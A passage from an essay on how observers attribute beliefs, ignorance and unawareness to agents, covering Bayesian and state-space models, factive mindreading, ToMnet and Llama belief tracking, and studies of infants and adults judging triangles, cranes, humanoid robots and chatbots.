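exp(β × expected payoff)

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose a cup in one of three boxes is worth 1 to a robot, and β is 3. If the robot is certain that the cup is in box A, it opens A about 91% of the time. If it has no idea where the cup is, each box has an expected payoff of one third, so it opens each a third of the time, whatever β is. A device with a β of 0 also opens each box a third of the time, whatever credences we give it.

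An observer who watches for longer can tell an ignorant robot with a good memory from the random device. After finding a box empty, the robot always tries a different one, while the device does so only two times in three. One such move is therefore 1.5 times as likely to come from the robot as from the device, and ten of them in separate trials are about 58 times as likely. Reopening the empty box even once is strong evidence for the random device.

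Baker and colleagues' observer can't reach that conclusion, because they use one value of β for all the agents in an experiment. It will still attribute some beliefs and desires to a random device. Suppose it has two hypotheses, which give the device's path probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003. Its confidence in them must add up to 1, so if it began with equal confidence in both, it ends up 75% sure of the better one, although both fit badly. If it also considered the hypothesis that the device moves at random, and this gave the path a probability of 0.02, it would be 83% sure of random movement.

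A Bayesian observer can represent an agent that has no beliefs if someone adds a suitable hypothesis. The experiments don't show whether people have such a hypothesis. Baker and colleagues produced 78 animations but analysed only 73, excluding five in which the agent's path didn't fit the assumption that it was rational. We might have learned the most from those five about what people think when a belief-based explanation fails. Baker and colleagues also suggest that people may expect rational behaviour even when others don't behave rationally.

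### Behaviour fits too many explanations

Adding more hypotheses creates another problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't infer from behaviour alone both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues it. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and faults, including false beliefs.

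Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Observing the agent more doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to determine what the agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy, or that it wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the agent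 wants the opposite and always picks what it considers the worst action. These comparisons depend on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann claim them only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition.

Their theorem is about goals, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs. Suppose a robot always opens the box in which it last saw the cup. All of these explanations fit:

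| What the robot wants | Where it thinks the cup is | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| To find the cup | Where it last saw it | Picks the best action |
| To avoid the cup | Where it last saw it | Picks the worst action |
| To avoid the cup | Anywhere except where it last saw it | Picks the best action |
| Nothing | It has no beliefs | Follows a fixed rule |

The last row is available for any behaviour, which supports Wilder's point that an observer must assume some standard of rationality before inferring beliefs from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. In Baker and colleagues' model, the normative assumption is that agents are roughly rational.

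The result is less damaging for beliefs than it may seem. The shortest program that reproduces the robot's behaviour may well store the cup's last known position and use it to choose a box. Someone who says the robot wants nothing and follows a rule can describe the rule with that same program, but the stored position is still there, and an engineer could look for it and change it. The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so it leaves open how much evidence from inside the robot would narrow the choice.

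### Knowing that one doesn't know

Economists often use a model of knowledge without probabilities. It starts with a set of states, Ω, each of which is a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states. For example, "the cup is in A" is the set of all states in which the cup is in A. For each state ω, the set P(ω) contains the states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true one. The agent knows that an event E has happened if E includes all of those states. The knowledge operator K turns E into the set of states in which the agent knows it:

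K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

Since K(E) is itself an event, we can also ask whether the agent knows that it knows E. The event ¬K(E) contains all the states in which the agent doesn't know E.

In the usual version of this model, an agent that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't. This suits a robot that is unsure which of three boxes holds the cup, but not an agent that has never thought of the question. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he has planned. He doesn't know this, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know it.

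Some economists hoped to describe such people by allowing more kinds of P. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a dog barks if a person breaks into a house (state *a*) and a cat howls if a dog gets in (state *b*). If neither gets in (state *c*), there is silence. Sherlock Holmes would infer from the silence that there was no intruder, but Watson doesn't make this inference and still considers all three states possible. So for Watson, P(*a*) = {*a*}, P(*b*) = {*b*} and P(*c*) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

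In state *c*, Watson doesn't know that a person broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he can't rule out state *a*. The same holds at every further level, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But the event that he is unaware of it is just {*c*}, and by the same test he is aware of {*c*}, so in the model he is aware of his own unawareness.

### Why the standard model rules out unawareness

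Dekel and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. They place three conditions on U:

- **Plausibility:** an agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E. A doctor in the 1940s who had never conceived of AIDS couldn't have listed it among the things she didn't know.
- **KU introspection:** an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. It may know that there are things it hasn't thought of, but if it could name one, it would have thought of it. In symbols, K(U(E)) is empty.
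- **AU introspection:** an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

The proof also needs a condition on knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. The event Ω contains every state, so it is bound to happen, and necessitation means that the agent always knows this. Any K that comes from a P meets this condition, because P(ω) can't contain anything outside Ω. The argument then runs as follows:

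1. By AU introspection, U(E) lies within U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) lies within ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. U(E) therefore lies within ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) is the whole of Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) must be empty too.

Since E could be any event, the agent is never unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that an agent aware of something knows the obvious truths about it, such as that the cup is in A if it is in A. Dekel and colleagues show that an agent unaware of even one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. They regard this kind of unawareness as trivial, but an agent with it resembles one without beliefs. If K(E) is empty and U(E) is Ω for every event E, all three conditions on U hold, and so does the weaker requirement.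 This model can therefore accommodate an agent that knows nothing more easily than the man who overlooked the driveway. However, no choice of P can describe the agent that knows nothing, since the agent knows Ω under every P.

### Smaller worlds for less aware agents

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states to describe the ways the world might be, both as the modeler sees them and as the agent does. If the agent has never thought of cats, the states it considers possible shouldn't mention them.

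*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) repairs the model by using several sets of states, which describe the world in more or less detail. Suppose the only questions are whether the cup is in A and whether the cat is in the room. The most detailed set has four states, one for each combination of answers. A second set has two states and describes only the cup, a third has two and describes only the cat, and the last has a single state that describes neither. If a robot has never thought of the cat, the states it considers possible all come from the set that describes only the cup, whether or not the cat is in the room.

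In this model, the negation of an event includes only states in which the question at issue has an answer. KU introspection still holds, so the robot doesn't know it is unaware of the cat in six of the nine states: the four detailed ones and the two about the cat alone. These six states make up the event that the robot doesn't know it is unaware of the cat. In the standard model, this event was all of Ω, so the robot had to know it. Here the robot considers only states about the cup, which are outside the event, so it doesn't know the event and the proof fails. Necessitation still holds because the robot knows the event that contains all nine states.

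The one-state set represents an agent that has neither question in mind. This is the closest the model comes to an agent without beliefs, but the agent might have any number of beliefs about things the modeller left out. The model also doesn't specify what such an agent would do.

Some researchers do not accept that the standard model needs replacing. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps it and revises necessitation instead. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the 1998 proof needs its conditions to hold in every state, even those included only to describe what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the conditions on U hold in the true state, necessitation holds in every state, and the agent is still unaware of something.

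They also give a new impossibility proof that applies even to the true state alone. It assumes that an agent aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of both parts. In a standard model, E is the same event as "E and Ω", so an agent aware of E must be aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the impossible event, so the agent must also be aware of the impossible event. That event is the same as "the impossible event and F" for any F, so the agent must be aware of every event F.

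Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by distinguishing senses of "aware", such as attending to something and merely having the concepts to think about it. They argue that in some important senses, including attention, an agent can be aware of a combination without being aware of each part. Which model to use therefore depends on what the agent lacks. A robot that isn't attending to the cat may only need a reminder, while one without the concept of a cat would need to learn it.

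### When it pays to record only knowledge

So far the observer has been able to use as much detail as the model allows, but real observers have limited attention and memory. In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) ask what such an observer should record about another agent. One option is factive mindreading, which tracks what others know but not what they believe. As Phillips and Norby point out in *Factive Theory of Mind*, someone who knows that the Queen is in Scotland can't represent another person as seeing her in Paris.

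In the task, an actor has to find an item in one of several boxes:

1. Someone puts the item in a box chosen at random. The actor sees this with probability Pr(A).
2. With probability Pr(D), someone then moves the item to a box chosen at random, which may be the same box again. The actor never sees this.
3. The actor chooses a box. An actor that saw the item go in chooses that box about 90% of the time, and one that didn't see it chooses at random.

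The observer sees everything and has to predict the actor's choice. It already knows where the item is, since it may want the item itself, so using that information takes up none of its limited capacity. Any information it keeps about the actor does. Quillien and Taylor-Davies measure the capacity used as mutual information, which is how much the observer's record reveals about what happened. For each capacity, they calculate which record gives the best predictions. They suppose only that evolution, development or learning may have led observers to something close to this record, not that observers do the calculation themselves.

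The main example has three boxes, with Pr(A) = 0.2 and Pr(D) = 0.05. The task then produces four kinds of case at very different frequencies. A false belief requires the actor to see the item go in and someone to move it to a different box, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.007.

| Case | What happened | Times in 3,000 | Factive observer expects | High-capacity observer expects |
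|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The actor didn't see the item go in | 2,400 | Any box | Any box |
| Knowledge | The actor saw it, and nobody touched it again | 570 | The item's box | The item's box |
| False belief | The actor saw it, and someone moved it elsewhere | 20 | Almost any box equally | The box where the actor last saw it |
| Accidentally true belief | The actor saw it, and someone took it out and put it back | 10 | Almost any box equally | The item's box |

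The factive observer uses only two records, "knows" and "doesn't know", and is wrong in about 1% of cases. Those cases include the ones that monkeys found difficult, such as when fruit leaves its box and returns.

A rough check on the calculation is to work out how many bits each kind of record needs, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A record of whether the actor knows where the item is takes about 0.70 bits on average. A full record of which box the actor believes it is in, if any, takes about 1.04. A mixed record, which covers knowledge or ignorance and includes the content of the belief only after a hidden move, takes about 0.80 and predicts just as well as the full record. If someone moved the item half the time, the mixed record would take slightly more bits than the full record, 1.08 compared with 1.04. Quillien and Taylor-Davies likewise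 found that high-capacity observers relied on mixed records when hidden moves were rare, and recorded the content of beliefs more often when they were common.

Extra capacity can make some predictions worse. An observer that keeps no record of the actor predicts best by giving the box that holds the item a probability of about 44%, since informed actors usually go there and ignorant ones sometimes do. When the actor's belief is accidentally true, this prediction is more accurate than the factive observer's, which gives each box about a third.

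The factive strategy depends on the observer knowing where the item is without using any of its limited capacity. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies counted that knowledge against the observer's capacity too, the strategy no longer emerged. It was also less useful when hidden moves were common or when most actors saw the item go in. The model doesn't explain why three-year-olds confidently say that Sally will look in the box where the marble really is, because its low-capacity observers lean only slightly towards the true location.

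### What is rare in this model

In the example, false beliefs are rare, but four in five actors have no information about where the item is. If agents without a relevant belief were always rare, the factive observer would have little reason to keep a separate record for them.

Yet even the high-capacity observers in the model record only that the actor is ignorant. An observer that always recorded the content of beliefs would represent the ignorant actor as giving every box an equal chance, while the factive observer makes no prediction. The two approaches give the same result here because Quillien and Taylor-Davies made ignorant actors choose at random. The results would differ if an actor knew only that the item wasn't in box C. An observer that represented this partial ignorance would expect the actor to try A or B, but one that made no prediction would still allow for C. Quillien and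 Taylor-Davies accept that richer records of ignorance might be worth the extra capacity if ignorant actors behaved less randomly.

Every agent in the model has beliefs, but we could add the device that lifts lids at random. If the device stood where it couldn't see the item go in, the factive observer would classify it as ignorant and predict it as well as anyone could. If it stood in full view of the boxes, the observer would classify it as knowing where the item was and would usually expect it to go straight there, which it would do only a third of the time. An observer that relies on what an agent could see will therefore make wrong predictions when the agent doesn't use what it sees.

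### Machines as observers

An observer can learn to predict agents without starting from the idea that they have beliefs. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the movements of simple agents on a grid. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarised its behaviour so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what it would do next. The researchers didn't build in any rule about how beliefs or goals lead to action.

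In one experiment, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed tendencies, such as often going left. ToMnet learned to estimate these tendencies from a few past moves about as well as the best possible statistical method could. In another, agents with limited sight were heading for an object when the researchers moved it. ToMnet learned to predict a change of course only if the agent could see the object being moved.

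ToMnet therefore had no special difficulty predicting agents without beliefs. It may have represented something like beliefs in the second experiment, but it didn't need to in the first. This suggests that Baker and colleagues' observer has trouble with such agents because of the hypotheses it starts with, not because they are inherently hard to predict. However, ToMnet was trained on many agents of the kind it would be tested on. A person who meets an unfamiliar machine has no such training, and may have to decide from a few seconds of behaviour whether to think about its beliefs at all.

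*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides mindreading into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to model another mind, and then working out what that mind contains. It argues that most tests of language models skip the first step. The usual tests are variations on the story of Sally and Anne, where the question makes it obvious that another mind has to be modelled. To check this, Wagner and colleagues asked models how many levels of belief each question in two difficult tests involved. GPT-4o was nearly always right, so the difficulty of those tests must lie mainly in the second step.

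They add that these tests assume each question has a single correct answer and that the story gives all the information needed to find it. That excludes many questions about ignorant characters. If nobody has told Anna which of three boxes holds the cup, there is no single right answer to where she will look. A model that always names a box may have no way to represent her ignorance, or it may just be answering the question as posed.

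Nikhil Prakash and colleagues allowed for ignorance in a 2025 study of how Llama 3 models keep track of characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the researchers ask the model what one of them believes a container holds. If that character had no way of seeing the contents, the right answer is "unknown". By swapping internal activity between runs on different stories, the researchers found that the model links each character to a container and its contents, and later looks up those links to answer. When the story says that one character can watch the other, a further link lets the model retrieve what the watcher saw.

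An answer of "unknown" could mean that the model represents the character as ignorant, or only that it found no link to look up. Researchers could investigate this by replacing the character with a bottle-filling machine that has no sensors, and letting the model choose between "unknown" and "it has no beliefs". If the model still answered "unknown", it would be treating a machine that can't observe anything the same way as a waiter who had his back turned.

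## Studies of people judging robots and chatbots

People readily use mental terms for things much simpler than a bottle-filling machine with no sensors, though few would attribute beliefs to the machine. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of geometric shapes, and the viewers explained the movements by attributing motives to the shapes. Later researchers have asked whether infants do the same, and whether adults expect robots to act on beliefs the robots may not have.

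### A triangle that chases a disk

In *Where will the triangle look for it?*, Surian and Geraci (2012) tested 24 infants with an average age of 17 months. The infants watched a red triangle chase a blue disk around a screen. The disk went through a Y-shaped tunnel and hid in a box near one of the upper exits, while the triangle waited at the bottom and turned to follow it. The triangle then left the screen for about a second, and the disk moved to a box near the other exit. The triangle came back, entered the tunnel and stayed out of sight for 3.5 seconds. An eye tracker recorded which box the infants looked at first during that time.

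Of the 23 infants who looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the triangle had last seen the disk. In another version, the triangle saw the disk change boxes before leaving, and 18 of 24 infants looked first at the disk's actual location. Eleven infants looked at the expected box both times, compared with about six by chance. A group of 11-month-olds did no better than chance.

The older infants may have attributed a false belief to the triangle, or they may have used a simple rule, such as that agents look for things where they last saw them. Surian and Geraci admit that the evidence can't rule out the second explanation, but they argue that infants would need a different rule for each of the many experiments in which they have succeeded, whereas a general understanding of how seeing leads to belief, and belief to action, would cover them all.

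That argument depends on an experiment that has not replicated well. In *How robust are anticipatory looking measures of Theory of Mind?*, Kulke, Reiß and colleagues showed the original videos to five-year-olds, adults (average age 24) and older adults (average age 71). The table compares their results with the original ones for the version in which the triangle has a false belief.

| Viewers | Study | First looks at the box where the triangle last saw the disk |
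|---|---|---|
| 11-month-olds | Surian and Geraci | 7 of 15 |
| 17-month-olds | Surian and Geraci | 17 of 23 |
| Five-year-olds | Kulke and colleagues | 24 of 53 |
| Adults | Kulke and colleagues | 26 of 55 |
| Older adults | Kulke and colleagues | 21 of 59 |

The viewers in the later study tended to look longer at the box that really held the disk. None of them were infants, so these results don't directly contradict the original finding. But most five-year-olds can say where Sally will look for her marble. If first looks were a good measure of what a viewer expects, the five-year-olds should have done well.

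Other tests that rely on where people look before an agent acts have similar problems. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, repeated four false-belief tasks of this kind. They reliably reproduced the result of only one, and that result disappeared when they removed flaws in the design. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a joint project of several laboratories, 703 adults looked in different places depending on whether an agent was knowledgeable or ignorant, but 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not show the predicted difference.

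### A toy crane

*Infants attribute false beliefs to a toy crane* (2020) describes an experiment that measured how long 16-month-old infants looked at an event after it happened. The infants saw a toy crane move repeatedly towards a box containing an object. While the crane was away, the object changed location. When the crane came back, the infants looked longer if it turned towards the object's new location, as if they had expected it to turn towards the old one. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, report that adults did not attribute a belief to the crane.

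One explanation is that infants attribute beliefs to anything that moves like an agent. Another is that they look longer at an unfamiliar combination of colours, shapes and movements. In that case, they would respond the same way whether a crane or a person did the reaching, because they wouldn't be thinking about beliefs.

A follow-up experiment by Burnside and colleagues makes the first explanation harder to accept. Two women waved to the infant. One then played with a cup and put it in a box, and the cup later moved to another box while she was away. In the test, the other woman, who had never seen where the cup was, reached into one of the boxes. The 54 infants, again about 16 months old, looked longer when she reached into the box that didn't fit the first woman's false belief. They had apparently carried the expectation over to someone who had no reason to hold that belief. If infants'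 expectations don't depend on what a particular individual has seen, their reaction to the crane is weak evidence that they attributed a belief to it.

The standard result with people is also in doubt. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) used the same general method and found no evidence that 18-month-olds expect anything in particular from someone with a false belief. The experiments on macaques are best read the same way. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* finds that the results that replicate come mostly from tests of factive mindreading. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues conclude, "We don't know yet". Two of these 15 researchers also worked on the crane study.

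### Mental and mechanical explanations of a robot

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) gave 106 Italian-speaking adults a questionnaire about the humanoid robot iCub. Each of its 34 scenes showed the robot in three photographs, with a slider underneath. One end of the slider had a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour, which might mention calibration or a malfunction, and the other end had a mental explanation, which might mention curiosity or a desire. Participants moved the slider towards the explanation they found more plausible.

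The average answer was 40.7 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), but answers tended to be near one end or the other, and the averages for individual scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 favoured mechanical explanations overall and 27 favoured mental ones.

The presence of people in a scene may have affected the answers. The 13 scenes in which the robot was with people had an average score of about 50, compared with about 35 for the other 21. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the number of people in a scene didn't explain the variation in answers, but they based this on which scenes participants answered alike, not on a comparison of these averages. The explanations also differed from scene to scene, so it is hard to be sure what caused the difference in scores.

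Moving the slider toward one explanation moves it away from the other, but as List argued, describing a system's algorithm is compatible with describing its goals. Someone who puts the slider near the mechanical end may therefore still think the robot has beliefs.

There is also no human score to compare with the robot's. When Marchesi and colleagues tried using photographs of a person, the participants found the task very strange and thought the person seemed robotic. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) introduced a later version of the test to measure how much people differ in their tendency to explain robots in mental terms.

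### Guessing what a robot can detect

An observer who is right to attribute beliefs to a robot can still be wrong about what it believes. For example, a cleaning robot may steer by a laser that passes through glass. Someone who assumes it has detected a glass table will expect it to go around, but it will drive into the table. This person correctly assumes that the robot avoids obstacles it detects, and is mistaken only about what its sensors can detect. The same mistake is more serious when someone steps in front of a heavy robot, assuming it has detected them.

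*The Perceptual Belief Problem*, by Thellman and Ziemke, is named for the difficulty of telling what a robot knows or believes about the things around it. They think the difficulty is especially great with robots because most people who deal with them don't understand how the machines perceive the world.

Thellman and Ziemke (2020) used a version of the false-belief task in *Do You See what I See?*. Viewers watched a humanoid robot on video as it faced two baskets, one of which held a ball. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot, moved the ball to the other basket and asked the robot where the ball was. The robot answered by pointing, and an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the viewers looked at before it pointed.

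When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 viewers who looked at either arm chose the one next to the ball's old location. They evidently assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through cloth. They would have been wrong if the robot had a sensor that could. When the curtain was transparent, four viewers looked at the arm next to the old location and six at the other, so the group didn't clearly expect the robot to see even what a person could.

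In another version, the baskets made distinctive sounds from which a person could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight viewers who looked at an arm looked at the same one. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that these viewers expected the robot to recognise the sounds, but also describe that arm as the one next to the ball's old location, so it is unclear what the result means. Few viewers were counted in any version because most of the 30 in each didn't look at either arm in time.

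The robot in the videos couldn't see, so it had no belief about the ball based on sight. Yet in a practice trial without the curtain, 20 of 22 viewers looked at the arm next to the ball, as they should have if the robot could see. Treating the robot as a believer worked because the videos showed it pointing where a robot that could see would point. That success was no evidence that the robot had the belief, and viewers couldn't use it to predict what the robot would do if someone moved the ball without changing whatever controlled its arm.

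### Learning by watching and being told

People can correct their guesses about a robot fairly quickly. In the next experiment, Thellman and Ziemke showed viewers a robot that did the opposite of what a person would do. It always pointed to the ball's new location when the curtain was opaque and to the old location when it was transparent. Viewers' predictions were 26% correct on the first trial, 64% on the second and 73% on the third, with little improvement after that.

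The viewers may have changed their minds about the robot's eyesight, or they may have learned a rule about its pointing, such as "it always gets it right", without considering what it could see. These would lead to different predictions if someone put the ball inside a thick metal safe. Viewers who had learned only the rule would still expect the robot to point to the ball, while viewers who thought the robot could see through cloth might have doubts.

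Thellman and Ziemke also tested whether telling people what the robot could detect improved their predictions. Across three kinds of trial, people with this information made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), and people without it made 16 out of 36 (44%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The information did help significantly when the robot could see through the opaque curtain, where the natural assumption was most misleading. The experiment was too small to show that explanations are useless, but it suggests that a sentence about a robot's sensors may not be enough to change what people expect of it.

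### Literal belief or convenient shorthand

Someone who says that a robot thinks the ball is in the left basket may mean it literally, or as shorthand for what its sensors last recorded. Marchesi and colleagues point out that people switch easily between ways of talking about a phone. People treat a beep as a signal that a message has arrived, but may ask a voice assistant why it is so stupid when it gives a wrong answer. Marchesi and colleagues accept that the people who took their questionnaire may have treated the robot only as if it had a mind.

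For Dennett, talking about a robot's beliefs as shorthand truly describes them if it predicts the robot's behavior well enough in enough situations. The distinction between shorthand and true description matters more to people who think belief also requires certain internal states or consciousness.

Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared how people explained the same behaviour, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning it, in a person and in a humanoid robot. People explained both in similar mental terms, but were less confident about the robot. This could mean that they were using the terms as shorthand, or that they meant them literally but weren't sure which mental states the robot had.

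Better evidence would come from what people do as a result of attributing a belief. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video of someone distracting a robot called Pepper and moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. About 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf think this was a mistake, because robots arguably cannot represent what others are thinking.

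The people who made this attribution were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when dividing resources. If they were using "believes" only as a figure of speech, it isn't obvious why they would also bargain differently. But the experimenters didn't control who made the attribution, and generally suspicious people may be quicker both to think of deception and to turn down a bad offer.

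Changing the device's goal could separate the two readings more directly. Suppose an observer says that the device described earlier, which rolls towards the nearest metal, knows where the steel cup is. An experimenter could then ask the observer what the device will do if its owner tells it to keep away from the cup. An observer who used "knows" as shorthand for the magnetic mechanism should expect it to roll towards the cup anyway. One who meant that the device had information it could use for any purpose should expect it to stay away, provided they also think it can follow instructions.

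### Giving up belief talk

The adults who watched the toy crane show that people don't attribute beliefs to everything that moves as if it had a purpose. Experience with robots might make people more cautious about attributing beliefs to them, but the evidence is weak. In Marchesi and colleagues' study, people who had some familiarity with robots scored 36.7 on average and the rest scored 41.5. The difference wasn't significant, and the first group had only 17 people.

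In Thellman and Ziemke's experiment, viewers could use the information about sensors to work out which beliefs the robot was likely to have, while still thinking of it as a believer. A stronger test would be to tell half the viewers that the robot couldn't see and that someone had programmed its arm movements in advance. Viewers who accepted this should stop looking at the arm next to the place where the robot "saw" the ball. But they would have no other way to predict the robot's movements unless they also learned what the program was.

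This is a practical reason for robots to explain themselves in terms of beliefs. Thellman and de Graaf recommend it because people prefer such explanations and find them easy to understand. If the map robot says it went to room 12 because it thought the parcel was there, its owner can tell it that the parcel has moved and expect it to go to the right room next time. If the route robot gave the same explanation, the owner would correct it, but it would still go back to room 12 the next morning. In *Explainable artificial agents*, Papagni (2022) defends attributing mental states to machines as long as it is obvious that they are artificial, and adds that machines should help people choose the kind of explanation that suits the situation. The second condition is needed because both delivery robots are obviously artificial, but the belief explanation is useful only for the map robot.

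### Chatbots

These results don't measure how many people attribute beliefs to chatbots, and neither do surveys that ask whether chatbots are conscious. Someone may be sure that a chatbot feels nothing and still say it believes Paris is the capital of France. Another person may suspect that it has experiences but think its answers change too often for it to have beliefs. Anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness can't consistently attribute beliefs to a chatbot they consider unconscious, but researchers can't assume that every respondent holds that theory.

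Wording matters even in a survey that doesn't ask about consciousness. When people say that a navigation system knows the way home, they may mean only that it gives the right directions. A "yes" to "Does the chatbot know the capital of France?" could likewise mean only that the chatbot gives the right answer. An advantage of "believes" is that beliefs can be wrong, so a survey could ask about a case in which the chatbot is mistaken.

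Suppose a reception chatbot has read that a meeting is in room 4, and the organiser then moves the meeting to room 6 without updating the chatbot. Nearly everyone would expect it to send visitors to room 4. Changing the goal works for the metal-seeking device, but here it may not distinguish people who mean "believes" literally from people who use it as shorthand. If the chatbot's task is to keep a noisy group away from the meeting, both kinds of speaker will probably expect it to steer the group away from room 4, because they know that chatbots can use the same text for different purposes. The experimenter would have to ask people what they meant, or whether they would take back the word "believes" after learning how the chatbot works.

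The perceptual belief problem also arises with chatbots, but the user has to guess which text a chatbot has received instead of what a robot's sensors have detected. Only some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations. Only some can open a web page when a user pastes in its address, and the rest receive just the address. A user who guesses wrong may expect a chatbot to remember an allergy mentioned last week, or to base its answer on a page it never opened. Researchers could easily adapt Thellman and Ziemke's last experiment to chatbots by telling half the users exactly what the chatbot has access to and asking everyone to predict its answers.

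Knowing what messages a chatbot has received would probably help users more than a general warning that it only predicts the next word. For example, users who know that the chatbot's last message about a meeting said room 4 can work out which room it will send a visitor to. The warning might persuade them to stop using the word "believes", but it wouldn't help them predict the room.
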